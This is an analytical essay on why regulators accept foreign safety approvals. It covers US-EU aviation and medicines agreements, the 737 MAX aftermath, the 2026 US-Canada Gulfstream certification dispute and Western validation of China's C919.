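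On 8 March 2019 the United States and the European Union made a bargain consisting of two decisions, which the FAA announced in *Aerospace Pact Lowers Fees on U.S. Companies and Opens European Access* (2019). One decision allowed EASA to reduce its fees for validating American products, and the other removed limits on the kinds of products that particular EU countries could export to the United States, so each side's exporters got something. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, called the decisions a "win, win" that gave both sides greater access to markets. Because he was a safety official, his description makes it hard to believe that exporters were a secondary concern.

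However, the fee cut covered only simple design changes, not new aircraft. In the 2024 study, nine of the 14 companies and industry groups that GAO interviewed still had trouble with how foreign authorities charged. EASA's fees recur for each year that a validation stays open, so exporters pay more when the agency is slow.

### What the safety authorities kept

In the 1982 circular, the FAA also says the agreements are "not considered to be Trade Agreements" but technical agreements, which serve only to help each side accept the other's test results and certificates. In the next sentence, however, the agency justifies them by saying that they spare manufacturers the unnecessary burden of repeating tests for every importing country. The denial therefore concerns only the type of agreement, and exporters are still the main beneficiaries.

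The choice of negotiators is better evidence for a safety motive. The State Department and the FAA drafted the old agreements, usually with the other country's airworthiness authority. The US Trade Representative's office and the Commerce Department could review each request, but so could the departments of defense and labor. In 2019, officials from the FAA and the European Commission's transport department, rather than trade officials, chaired the board that oversees the US-EU agreement.

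US law also limits what the FAA can concede. Before it issues a type certificate, it must find that the design meets American standards. A second FAA page, *Bilateral Agreements*, last updated in 2023, explains that an agreement gives the agency another way to make this finding but does not relieve it of the duty. The FAA can use a French certificate, for example, as evidence for its own finding. The restriction on countries without agreements therefore also has a safety rationale, since the FAA would have little basis for trusting certificates from an authority it had never assessed.

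Those assessments are thorough. The FAA looks at the foreign authority's competence and legal powers, the country's aviation laws and the skill of its manufacturers. Reaching an agreement usually takes three to seven years. Before the agreement with the EU, the FAA audited EASA in January 2005 and returned in February 2006. It also followed some of EASA's certification projects as they happened, to learn how the agency worked. Exporters would have been better off with a faster process, so it seems they had to wait for the regulators.

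An agreement could also exclude some of what the partner's industry made. The procedures that the United States and Russia agreed in 1998 covered large transport aircraft only if they carried cargo and had FAA-certified engines, propellers and avionics. Russia also built passenger airliners, which its exporters presumably wanted included. The restriction protected American passengers, but it also shielded American airliner makers from a competitor, so either motive could explain it.

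Many countries accepted American aircraft without any agreement, which is the hardest fact for a simple version of the trade explanation to account for. The FAA notes in the circular that neither US law nor any treaty required an agreement. As recently as 2015, according to Dillingham, some countries accepted an FAA approval outright as evidence that a product was safe. This unilateral recognition fits the earlier example of a state with no exports and too few inspectors.

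Regulators will therefore accept a foreign safety approval without a trade motive, at least if they trust the authority that issued it and would struggle to do the work themselves. A trade motive explains why some countries went further and negotiated a treaty. For the United States, a treaty helps exporters most in countries that have an aircraft industry and an authority capable of running its own certification, because those countries could otherwise insist on a full certification. American firms made almost 4,000 applications for foreign validation from 2019 to 2021, three quarters of them to the five large markets, while the FAA validated only about 1,000 foreign products.

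### The 737 MAX and the limits of exporters' influence

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, two days after the decision on fees. The crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and EASA and other authorities had validated the FAA's certificate. Exporters still wanted quick approvals after the crashes, but foreign regulators now had a reason to doubt the FAA's judgment.

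From May 2022 to January 2024, GAO studied what happened next. It interviewed 14 aircraft, engine and component makers and trade groups. It started with those the FAA named as most involved in validations, then asked each for further names until no new ones came up. It also spoke to the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada and Japan, but those of the EU, China and the United Kingdom declined. Most of the evidence therefore comes from exporters, and GAO warns that their views can't be generalised to the whole industry.

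All 14 told GAO that foreign authorities were getting more involved and asking for more information, which made the timing of approvals unpredictable. Many said the requests had also lengthened validations. Twelve of the 14 attributed at least part of the change to a loss of trust in the FAA after the crashes. Some of the new questions were about how pilots interact with the controls and how they can be expected to react when something goes wrong. Foreign authorities had generally accepted the FAA's findings on these points before. FAA officials confirmed that some authorities had been asking for more data and more tests, so the exporters were probably not just exaggerating.

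The crashes were one of several causes. Thirteen of the 14 thought that American rules had diverged from foreign ones, partly because EASA updates its rules much faster than the FAA. Eleven thought that some authorities were asking questions to learn about new technology. Before the crashes, 13 of the 15 companies in the 2015 study had already reported delays. The size of the later increase is unknown because the FAA did not record how many requests foreign authorities made and had never evaluated the validation process as a whole. GAO recommended that the FAA set measurable goals and collect the data to track them, and the FAA agreed.

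Two cases in the study show that an exporter has little power once a validation has begun, because delay hurts the exporter more than the foreign authority. In 2012, one company applied for an American certificate and a foreign validation of a new airplane at the same time. The FAA certified the airplane in 2018, but the foreign authority took another 15 months, and the company had to pay penalties for late deliveries. It blamed staff turnover at the foreign authority and disagreements over rules that the two countries had supposedly harmonised. In the other case, a foreign authority asked an engine maker for technical data that the company believed was outside the agreed work plan. The company eventually handed over the data to avoid delaying the airplane that would use the engine.

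The foreign authorities could do this without breaking any agreement. None of the five agreements sets a deadline for a technical validation, and the importing authority decides how much to examine, so one that had lost some of its trust in the FAA could ask more questions. The agreement with the EU also allows stronger measures. Each side may set its own level of safety and act immediately against a danger. If consultations fail, it may suspend its acceptance of disputed findings after 30 days' notice, and it may leave the agreement after 60 days' notice.

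The OECD's formula for when to accept a foreign certificate predicts this response, because an FAA certificate now seemed more likely to be wrong and an error could kill hundreds of people. Some of the authorities may have had self-interested reasons, since delays for Boeing help Airbus and a long validation earns EASA more in fees. The US-Canada dispute of 2026 and the treatment of Chinese airliners give stronger grounds for the same suspicion. But a regulator that only wanted to obstruct American exporters would have had no particular reason to concentrate on flight controls and pilots' reactions. The FAA itself later required changes to the flight controls of newer versions of the 737 MAX.

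The way the three routes divide up the work also suggests that exporters' influence is limited. The easiest route covers small changes to existing designs, while new airliners get the most scrutiny. If exporters had written the rules, the easiest route would probably cover the products that matter most to them, including new airliners. Exporters seem able to secure an agreement and reduce its running costs, but they have not been able to make a foreign authority accept a high-risk design that it has come to doubt.

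### Validation in 2026

The FAA and EASA have continued to reduce duplicate work on simpler products. In September 2017 they signed revised procedures that let each accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement (AviTrader, *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement*, 2017). They went further in October 2024 with an arrangement for low-risk aircraft, which they updated in February 2026. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, sets out the terms, which apply to gliders, balloons, small propeller aircraft and small helicopters of conventional design.

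For these products, the importing authority reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the noise and emissions data, and it has two months to comment. It still gets involved if a design needs special safety conditions or a new way of showing compliance. Otherwise the home authority does the checking, including against the importing side's own rules. The aim is to accept such aircraft automatically after two years of experience. An R66-type helicopter, with one main rotor and one tail rotor, would probably qualify.

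This arrangement seems to have come more from regulators than from exporters. The letter does not mention trade or market access. Both agencies have limited staff and want to spend their time on innovative and riskier projects. Like telephones, low-risk aircraft are also a sensible place for a cautious regulator to start.

Progress on complex aircraft is less certain. In June 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it and EASA had pledged to streamline approvals of advanced technologies and to exchange more information about safety oversight. The announcement gives no deadlines for validations.

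Boeing's latest airliners show that a second approval still matters. The FAA (2026) certified the 737 MAX 7 in August after almost a decade of review. On 20 October it certified the larger MAX 10, for which airlines had placed 1,555 orders, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA had required safety improvements to the MAX 10, including an enhanced sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air, but Canada and the EU still had to approve the aircraft themselves. A Boeing executive expected their authorities to finish in "probably a couple months", as reported in *FAA certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026), and Boeing planned to deliver the first one to the Canadian airline WestJet early in 2027.

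At Boeing's plant that day, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, argued that the United States must certify aircraft faster to keep beating its European and Chinese competitors. Faster certification may help Boeing at home. But if foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had become less careful, they could lengthen their own reviews, and Boeing could lose some of the time it had gained.

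## Were the medicines agreements made for exporters or for inspectors?

Medicines regulators have a stronger reason than aviation authorities to accept foreign checks, because medicines come from thousands of factories around the world, while only a few countries build airliners. For the United States and the European Union, this reason seems to have mattered more than exporters' demand. Trade officials and large companies obtained a treaty in 1998, but the two sides left its medicines annex largely unused until 2017. By then the FDA badly needed the inspectors' time that the annex would free.

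### What the agreements recognise

Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator decides from trial results whether it is safe and effective. Inspectors also check the factory, and for some products an official laboratory tests each batch. The 14 agreements that the National Academies list deal almost entirely with factories and batches, though a few also cover inspections of the laboratories that test drugs before human trials.

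The US-EU annex covers only factory inspections. Holston (1998), then an FDA deputy commissioner, stressed to Congress in *Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* that it did not extend to reviewing or approving applications to sell a drug. European regulators apparently wanted the same limit. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD 2001) reported that they conceded recognition should never apply to product approvals. A French company whose factory passes a French inspection therefore still has to persuade the FDA that its drug works, so exporters gain less from such an agreement than aircraft makers gain from theirs.

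The long American argument over Canadian drugs shows how reluctant a regulator can be to accept foreign approvals. Bollyky and Kesselheim (2020), in *Reputation and Authority*, point out that to import cheaper medicines from Canada, the United States would have to rely on Canada's approval and oversight of each product. In a 2019 poll, four out of five Americans favoured such imports, and presidents of both parties have supported them. A 2003 law allowed them if the health secretary certified that they would add no risk and would save consumers a significant amount. No secretary did so for the next sixteen years. The 2020 certification made the states and other sponsors that wanted to import drugs responsible for meeting the same two conditions.

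Bollyky and Kesselheim attribute this to the FDA's concern for its reputation. FDA officials call the agency the "gold standard" of drug review, and it has resisted anything that might damage that reputation, including measures to lower prices or help trade. The prospect of a large gain for American buyers evidently did not change its position.

### How a trade plan displaced a regulators' plan

The FDA was more willing to accept foreign help with inspections. It made agreements on factory inspections with Switzerland in 1968, Sweden in 1972 and Canada in 1973. Holston says the agency realised in the 1970s that it could not increase foreign inspections as fast as imports grew. In the early 1990s the FDA was discussing a similar memorandum with the European Commission department responsible for industrial products, including medicines.

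In 1993 the Commission changed its approach and began a plan to expand market access through mutual recognition agreements with major trading partners. Its long-term goal was for importing countries to accept products approved under European rules without further scrutiny. The Commission's trade department took charge of the plan, and the industrial department lost its authority to negotiate the memorandum. The FDA decided it could still achieve its aims in the trade talks, so it continued negotiating there.

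Big companies also wanted the agreement. TACD reports that the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a coalition of major American and European corporations, championed recognition under the slogan "tested once, approved everywhere". In 1997 Congress required the FDA to support the US Trade Representative's efforts to reach recognition agreements with the EU. The preamble to the 1998 treaty, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, begins with the friendship between the two sides. It then states their wish to facilitate trade and describes recognition as an important means of enhancing market access, before mentioning health and safety.

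The FDA listed its objectives in a different order, starting with better protection for American consumers. The next two concerned getting information about European regulators and from them, and the last was to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry. Holston told Congress that European trade negotiators had sometimes assumed that trade issues mattered most, and that the Americans had made clear that health and safety would take precedence.

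The annex supports her account, although she had an obvious reason to emphasise her agency's independence before a congressional oversight committee. The FDA could ask for more information about a European report and carry out its own inspection if it had a serious concern about a product. No European authority could join the list of recognised inspectorates without the FDA's consent. The FDA also obtained a written promise that it, not the trade representative, would cast the American vote on health matters within its powers. The treaty was a trade project by the tests for telling a trade motive from a safety motive, but the safety regulator gave up very little.

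### What consumer groups objected to

These safeguards did not satisfy consumer groups. Public Citizen (2000), an American advocacy organisation that belonged to TACD, complained to the FDA that the annex's criteria for an equivalent regulator were too vague. One criterion required the foreign authority to have the power to inspect factories. Public Citizen wanted to know whether the authority used that power, how many factories it visited each year, how long each visit lasted, and whether it punished similar faults as severely as the FDA did.

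Its other main complaint was secrecy. The joint committee that would decide which authorities were equivalent met in private. The FDA did not intend to publish each proposed decision for comment, although its procedure for foreign food-safety systems required it to do so. Americans could request the FDA's inspection reports under freedom of information law, but nobody had promised them the same access to European reports.

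TACD also objected that European inspectors would apply European manufacturing standards, while the FDA had told Congress that American requirements would still have to be met. Both descriptions seem correct, because the inspectors would check the factory against their own rules and the FDA would use their report to decide whether it complied with American ones. This works only if the report contains the information the FDA needs, and the annex defined equivalence in those terms.

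### Why the annex stayed largely unused

The annex took effect in December 1998 and gave the FDA three years to assess the inspectorates of all 15 EU countries. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) reported the FDA's estimate that the assessments and the first year of operation would take about $10 million and 125 staff-years. The FDA had already spent some $3 million on negotiations and preparations. It had not worked out how to apply the annex's roughly 30 criteria, so the vagueness Public Citizen complained about was a practical problem for the FDA too.

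TACD reported that by March 2001 the FDA had admitted it could finish assessing only the United Kingdom before the November deadline. The agency blamed a shortage of resources and a lack of cooperation from European regulators. The two sides had not even agreed on who would translate the inspection reports.

The trade magazine PharmTech reports two further obstacles. The sides disagreed over how far to protect companies' confidential information, and the FDA doubted that every national authority in the EU was competent. That doubt became more serious when the EU admitted ten more countries in 2004, because the FDA would have had to assess their inspectorates as well.

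The costs and benefits were also badly distributed. Exporters would save money once the annex worked, but the FDA had to pay for confidence building in advance, and its budget did not cover it. The FDA's own gain was smaller than it might appear, because US law in 1998 required it to inspect domestic drug factories every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. If the agency was short of inspectors, it could visit European factories less often without a treaty or 125 staff-years of assessments.

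Regulators also had cheaper ways to cooperate, which reduced costs without a treaty. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015) found that in medicines and medical devices, near-global cooperation between regulators had overtaken the narrow 1998 agreement.

### What changed before 2017

The FDA's workload kept growing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, shipments of FDA-regulated imports, which include food and medical devices as well as drugs, rose from six million to 24 million in a decade and came to involve more than 300,000 facilities in 150 countries.

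In 2008 investigators found contaminated heparin from China. According to *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World With Increased Recognition and Reliance* (Gostin, Wood and Cuff, 2020), the Bush administration then authorised the FDA to coordinate some inspections in China and India with European and Australian regulators. None of these regulators could easily cover Asian factories alone. Each inspector the FDA sent to a European factory with a good record was unavailable to inspect factories that worried it more.

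Congress changed the law in 2012. *Brave New World* (Schwartz, 2017), a post on the FDA Law Blog, reprints the relevant section, which lets the US government recognise foreign inspections "in order to facilitate risk-based inspections" if it has found the foreign authority capable of meeting American requirements. The FDA may use the results as evidence that a factory complies with US law. The section does not mention trade or exporters, whereas the 1997 law directed the FDA to support trade negotiators.

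The new law also changed the name of the FDA's test from equivalence to capability. Under USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, agreed in 2017, the FDA assesses whether each European authority is capable, while the EU still assesses whether the FDA is equivalent. The FDA's old and new tests differ less than their names suggest, since neither required foreign inspectors to follow the FDA's exact procedures.

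Building confidence probably also took less work than before. From 2014, FDA experts went to Europe to watch EU officials audit each of the 28 national inspectorates, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). The FDA still had to judge every country, but it could base much of that judgment on the EU audits.

Schwartz doubted that the FDA was ready to judge other regulators. He argued that its own inspections were inconsistent and that it had no reliable method for comparing the quality of different factories. He thought it should fix these problems before delegating European inspections to people with no training in its requirements. This is a reasonable objection to the FDA's assessments but a weaker one to recognition itself, because if FDA inspections are inconsistent, having the FDA inspect a factory again is also less useful.

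### The trade talks that failed

Trade officials were still involved at this stage. The United States and the EU were negotiating a much larger trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), and the talks included recognition of factory inspections. Covington's *TTIP as a Platform for Progress in Pharma and Medtech Regulations* (2016), a law firm article, reports that the European Commission wanted to speed up the audits and finish all of them before TTIP was signed. A Commission report quoted in *End of TTIP?* gave January 2017 as a possible date for concluding the inspection agreement. The trade talks may therefore have given the regulators a deadline and some political support.

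TTIP stalled after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, but the inspection agreement survived, and the two sides announced it in early March 2017. RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the expected benefits were fewer duplicate inspections, lower costs and more resources for higher-risk parts of the world.

If one side had offered recognition mainly to get something else in TTIP, it should have stalled along with the rest. Its survival suggests that the regulators wanted it for their own reasons. This isn't proof, because drug companies still wanted to avoid second inspections, and the 1998 treaty let the two sides amend an annex instead of negotiating a new agreement. But the companies had wanted that for nearly twenty years, while the regulators' need for recognition and their legal powers had changed much more.

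### What 157 deferred inspections are worth

The new annex took effect on 1 November 2017. Abdoo reported that by early December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European authorities had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs.

The deferrals amount to about 75 a year. For scale, Holston put the FDA's total for 1997 at 390 foreign firms, including makers of veterinary and biological products. The saving was therefore useful but not enormous. It was likely to grow, because the FDA recognised only some EU countries at first and did not finish recognising the rest for human medicines until July 2019.

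These figures don't show how much money anyone saved, because Abdoo gives no cost per inspection and the FDA may carry out a deferred inspection later. He also doesn't say how many American factories European inspectors skipped, so we can learn little from the count about what American exporters gained.

The effect on health is even less clear. Suppose all 75 inspections a year went to riskier factories instead, and inspectors found dangerous faults at 15% of them, compared with 5% of the European ones. The FDA would then catch seven or eight more dangerous factories a year. Those percentages are invented, and calculating the real benefit would require knowing where the freed inspectors went and what they found.

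Abdoo, the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, agreed that the agency needed more than operational data. Lutter and Zorn were harsher in a report for George Washington University, finding that the FDA published ample information about its agreements with foreign regulators but nothing meaningful about its progress in implementing them.

### Who had to wait for whom

The order in which the FDA recognised European authorities does not look like one exporters would have chosen. France and Italy, which have large medicines industries, were in the first group in November 2017, but so were Malta and Croatia. Ireland followed only in June 2018, Belgium in November 2018 and Germany in June 2019. Germany may have come late because its federal states carry out inspections, which gave the FDA more to assess. If so, the difficulty of the assessment still took priority over the volume of trade.

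The FDA also limited what it accepted from some authorities, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Its finding on Malta excludes sterile medicines. For Slovakia, it accepts inspections only of plants that make a single chemically synthesised ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. These restrictions are easier to explain as a response to the assessments' findings than as a concession to any exporter.

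American exporters gained a further benefit only once the FDA had recognised the authorities of every EU country. EU law normally requires medicines to go through another set of batch controls after import, even if the manufacturer has already tested them. The EMA lifted this duty for human medicines made and tested in the United States on 11 July 2019, the day the FDA recognised Slovakia, the last EU country on its list. The annex began to cover veterinary medicines on 30 May 2023, when the FDA recognised 16 countries' authorities. The FDA finished recognising the rest on 29 May 2026, and the duty to repeat the controls on veterinary medicines ended that day.

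| What one side accepts from the other | Since | Who is spared work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of human medicine factories at home | November 2017 | Regulators and exporters on both sides |
| Batch controls on human medicines made in the United States | July 2019 | American exporters and their EU importers |
| Inspections of veterinary medicine factories at home | May 2023; all EU countries by May 2026 | Regulators and exporters on both sides |
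| Batch controls on veterinary medicines made in the United States | May 2026 | American exporters and their EU importers |
| FDA inspections in other countries | October 2025, case by case | European regulators and companies supplied from those countries |

The last row of the table is the best evidence that inspectors' needs were driving the agreement by then. Since October 2025, European authorities have been able to postpone inspecting a factory in India, for example, if the FDA has already inspected it. This does not open the American market to European exporters or the European market to factories in the United States. Some European companies that buy ingredients in India may get faster approval, but the arrangement is useful mainly because both regulators have to monitor the same distant factories.

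### Should trade officials negotiate these agreements?

The FDA asked the National Academies to study recognition in medicines, and their 2020 report found that the agreements had usually come out of trade negotiations. They typically aimed both to reduce technical barriers to trade and to promote public health. The 2017 annex combines these aims in one sentence, which begins "facilitate trade and benefit public health". The committee also found surprisingly little data on whether such agreements had succeeded, although some were many years old. It called on regulators to agree on measures of success and track them.

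The National Academies recommended that medicines regulators be the main designers of future agreements, so that public health would come first. Three committee members, Murray Lumpkin, Lembit Rago and Katherine Bond, did not fully agree, because they thought the recommendation still left trade officials in charge of negotiating, overseeing and concluding the agreements. They wanted regulators to be able to do all of this themselves, away from what they called the "competitive business dynamic" of trade talks.

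The history of the 1998 agreement partly supports them. The Commission's trade plan ended the FDA's talks on a memorandum between regulators, which might have produced something useful sooner. But the FDA controlled the negotiation of the medicines annex and still couldn't put it into effect. Removing the trade officials would not have given the FDA the staff to assess 15 inspectorates, and the project might have lost the political support that TTIP later provided.

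### Recognition without an export gain

Regulators sometimes use foreign decisions even when their country's exporters get nothing in return. Bollyky and Kesselheim find that medicines regulators have accepted foreign regulation as equivalent either as part of a trade initiative or because they could not do their basic job without foreign help. For a long time neither reason applied well to the FDA, which would not risk its reputation for trade and thought it could manage alone. This helps explain why the 1998 annex failed and why the FDA became more interested in mutual recognition as its foreign workload grew.

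The United Kingdom is a good test because it has an experienced regulator and a drug industry with plenty to export. Since January 2024, under its International Recognition Procedure, a company can use an approval from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore to support its British application. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 days in others. It can still refuse, so the procedure is closer to reliance than to recognition by the usual definitions. None of the foreign authorities has to treat a British approval the same way, so British exporters get no new access abroad. The regulator does save work, and patients may get new medicines sooner.

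Countries with poorly resourced regulators, like the state in the earlier example with no exports and too few inspectors, have an even stronger reason to accept foreign approvals without reciprocity. Many countries lack a capable medicines regulator, so their alternative may be a poor review or none at all, and even an imperfect foreign decision can make patients safer.

The somewhat richer regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland share the work of assessing medicines. They too told the National Academies that relying on each other was the only way to keep up with demand. Australia and Canada also have a formal recognition agreement, made easier by their similar rules and common language.

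Unilateral acceptance can therefore extend to drug approvals themselves, which the treaties leave out. If exporters' demand were the main force behind recognition, we would expect the treaties to cover approvals, because exporters would gain far more from that than from avoiding a second inspection. Regulators seem willing to accept a foreign approval when they need the help and can still refuse it, but reluctant to promise in advance to accept every approval from a partner.

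Exporters' demand was enough to produce a treaty between the United States and the EU, but not to make it work for medicines. The medicines annex came into use only after the FDA urgently needed its inspectors elsewhere, a law let it use foreign inspections to free them, and it had a practical way to assess the European authorities. The saving from ending duplicate inspections explains the agreement if it includes inspectors' time as well as exporters' money.

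## What happens to recognition when the parties are rivals?

American and European medicines regulators weren't competing, and by 2017 both could use the inspectors' time that recognition would free. Aircraft makers are more often direct rivals, and a government that approves a foreign jet may reduce a domestic company's sales. Governments also quarrel over matters unrelated to the product. Market access gives them a reason to maintain recognition during such quarrels, but each side can also threaten to cut off the other's access.

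### Canada and the Gulfstream jets

In a post on 29 January 2026, President Donald Trump accused Canada of having "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify four business jets from the American company Gulfstream (Vasile, *Trump Threatens to Decertify Canadian Aircraft*). He wrote that the United States was decertifying the Global Express, a business jet from Gulfstream's Canadian rival Bombardier, and every other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the four models. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft.

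Gulfstream's applications for Canadian certification were much older than the threat (AIN, *Gulfstream Confirms Delay over Canadian Type Certification of Business Jets*, 2026; Lynch, *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | The FAA certifies the G500 and the G600 |
| About 2020 | Gulfstream applies for Canadian approval of both |
| 2024 | The FAA certifies the G700, and Gulfstream applies in Canada for the G700 and G800 |
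| April 2025 | The FAA and EASA certify the G800 |
| 29 January 2026 | Trump makes his threat |
| 15 February 2026 | Canada approves the G500 and G600 |
| 23 February 2026 | Canada approves the G700 and G800 |

Trump's threat would have hurt Americans as well as Canadians. Price and Gillies (2026), in *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff*, cite a count of 150 Global Express jets on the US register, with 115 operators. The register held more than 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft, according to Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. Bombardier also employed 3,000 people in the United States and bought from 2,800 American suppliers. Within a day the White House said the president did not mean aircraft already in service, but Bombardier could still lose its American sales because the threat to new aircraft remained.

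The president probably could not have carried out even the narrower threat. The FAA issues and revokes American certificates, and the statute cited in *Canadian aircraft decertification* (Faust, 2026) lets it revoke one when safety and the public interest require it. A delay in Ottawa doesn't make a Bombardier jet less safe. AIN reported that legal and industry experts at a business-aviation conference in London generally agreed that the plan had no legal basis. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said that decertification for trade reasons "does not happen".

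Governments have suspended safety approvals for other political reasons, though. In March 2022 EASA suspended the certificates of Russian aircraft as part of the EU's response to the invasion of Ukraine. The FAA lowered its safety rating of Russia but left its own certificates for Russian aircraft in force.

The tariff threat was more plausible, because Congress has given the president several powers to impose tariffs. Faust expected the formal process to take weeks or months. The United States had carried out neither threat by the time Canada approved the last two jets, but Bombardier's customers and lenders had already been forced to consider that it might.

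### What Canada approved

Canada's approvals were narrower than they first appeared. McMillin reports in *Transport Canada Takes 'Rare' Action With Gulfstream Certification* that the regulator approved five individual aircraft rather than the four models. Transport Canada's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2026) for the two older models lists two G500s and one G600. The regulator must review another aircraft's configuration and manuals before adding it to the list.

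Canada accepted most of the rules the FAA used to certify the jets, but the data sheet adds nine Canadian requirements for the G500 and eight for the G600. One concerns operation after the aircraft has stood on the ground in severe cold. The data sheet lists these requirements as part of the standard for approval, which doesn't imply that the jets failed to meet them, though Niles, in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*, took them to be points on which the jets had apparently fallen short.

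According to AvBrief's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700, G800*, Transport Canada says the list is short because it names the aircraft then on their way to Canadian buyers, and that it will grow as Gulfstream sells more. That may be the full explanation. The arrangement also let Canada satisfy Trump's demand while keeping control over each later sale, and it limited the number of people at risk if an approval turned out to be wrong.

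### The unfinished icing tests

The water in jet fuel can freeze and block the flow of fuel to the engines, and Gulfstream had not yet shown by full-scale testing that its G700 and G800 could cope with this. In January 2024 the FAA temporarily exempted both models from parts of its icing rules so that Gulfstream could sell them while it developed the test. The terms required Gulfstream to finish testing by the middle of 2026 and comply fully by the end of that year (JustHelicopters, *FAA extends Gulfstream G700 G800 fuel icing exemption through 2026*).

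According to Faust, European and British regulators also accepted a temporary solution, with strict inspections in the meantime. One precaution was to drain water from the bottom of the tanks every day. Transport Canada objected to this precaution during EASA's consultation in 2024. It argued that draining does not remove water dissolved in the fuel, and it wanted Gulfstream to demonstrate compliance through representative full-scale tests. The objection is good evidence that Canada's safety concern was genuine, because it came long before Trump's threat.

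After Canada had approved the older pair, ch-aviation still described the newer pair as waiting for the icing tests to finish. Canada approved the newer pair about a week later. That decision did not release Gulfstream from the FAA's exemption terms, which still require the company to show full compliance by 31 December 2026, more than ten months after the Canadian approval.

### Did the threat change a safety decision?

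Canada had resisted a temporary solution to the icing problem, but it approved the jets 25 days after the threat, while the FAA still had a temporary solution in place. Transport Canada may have given way on safety by accepting evidence in February that it would have rejected in January. It may instead have received new test results, or concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for a handful of aircraft it had examined individually.

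Richard Leblanc, who teaches governance and ethics at York University in Toronto, asked, "Is something now being certified that was less than adequate earlier?" He added that he was not alleging that anyone had cut corners. Transport Canada did not immediately respond to questions from the press. A record of the icing evidence the regulator had on each date would settle the matter.

Canada's ministers denied that politics had affected the decision. Steven MacKinnon, the transport minister, said he got involved in certification only to make sure officials kept people's safety in mind, and that Gulfstream's applications had been at various stages. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, had called the process "well underway" the day after the threat.

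Some evidence supports this account for the G500 and G600. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* found that Transport Canada had approved a special condition for the two jets on 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the threat. The work was therefore already under way, and the threat probably just hurried its last stage. The electronic signature on the certificate dates from about 9.30 on a Sunday morning in Ottawa, which suggests some urgency.

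The government was clearly also thinking about trade. Within a day of the threat, MacKinnon spoke to the head of Bombardier and to senior leaders of Gulfstream's parent company. His department then said it wanted to resolve the matter safely "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). None of this shows that a minister told an engineer what to conclude, but officials working on the file must have known that a refusal could put that access at risk.

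The suspicion that Canada was protecting Bombardier is also hard to dismiss completely. The icing exemption covers only the newer models, so it can't explain why the G500 and G600 waited six years. Canadian Aviator's *Some Gulfstream Jets Receive TC Certification* mentions reports of at least six Canadian buyers waiting for those two models, and some such buyers might have turned to Bombardier. But Canada had certified many earlier Gulfstreams, including the G650, another large business jet. A regulator trying to protect Bombardier would presumably have obstructed those too.

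### Chinese airliners and Western approval

The C919, a single-aisle airliner made by the Chinese state-owned manufacturer COMAC, competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China's aviation authority, the CAAC, certified it in September 2022, and it began carrying passengers in China the following May. Most large foreign airlines would want it to have European or American approval before buying it.

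China has aviation safety agreements with both the United States and the EU. The US-China agreement dates from 2005, but the procedures for carrying it out took effect only in October 2017. They set out how each authority may use the other's approvals of designs, factories and individual aircraft, and how the two cooperate on faults that appear in service. The EU and China signed a similar agreement in 2019, which entered into force in September 2020. A Chinese airliner can be submitted for validation under either agreement, but approval is not guaranteed.

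COMAC applied to EASA for approval of the C919 in 2016. In April 2025 EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said that approval would take another three to six years, which would put it between 2028 and 2031. As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has approved the aircraft.

The delay has a good technical explanation. The C919 is the largest airliner the CAAC has certified, and EASA has far less experience of the CAAC's work than of the FAA's. After the 737 MAX crashes, foreign authorities began to re-examine even the FAA's findings on flight controls, so it would be strange if they accepted the CAAC's findings on a new airliner with fewer questions. The FAA had followed the CAAC's certification of COMAC's smaller regional jet, the ARJ21, but never certified it.

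The commercial explanation is that every year of delay protects Airbus and Boeing from a new competitor. Yet an earlier competitor, Bombardier's CS100, won approval from both EASA and the FAA in June 2016, six months after Canada certified it. It competed with the smallest Airbus and Boeing airliners, and Airbus did not yet own any of the programme. When the United States acted against Bombardier's airliner in 2017, it used import duties, as Price and Gillies recall, and a US trade tribunal later found that Bombardier had not injured American industry.

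The CS100 case shows that competition alone need not delay an approval. It doesn't rule out EASA favouring Airbus in the C919's case, because Canada was an ally with a long-established aviation authority, while China is not an ally and is less familiar to European engineers. The EU also has a commercial reason not to obstruct COMAC. China is one of Airbus's largest markets, and Airbus assembles A320s in Tianjin. If China believed EASA was stalling, its airlines could order fewer A320s.

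The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 and EASA did so in January 2021, but China's regulator, the CAAC, waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The CAAC had asked for design changes and pilot training, so it had safety reasons to give for the delay. Trade relations between China and the United States were also poor at the time, and Boeing had few ways to find out whether safety or trade mattered more.

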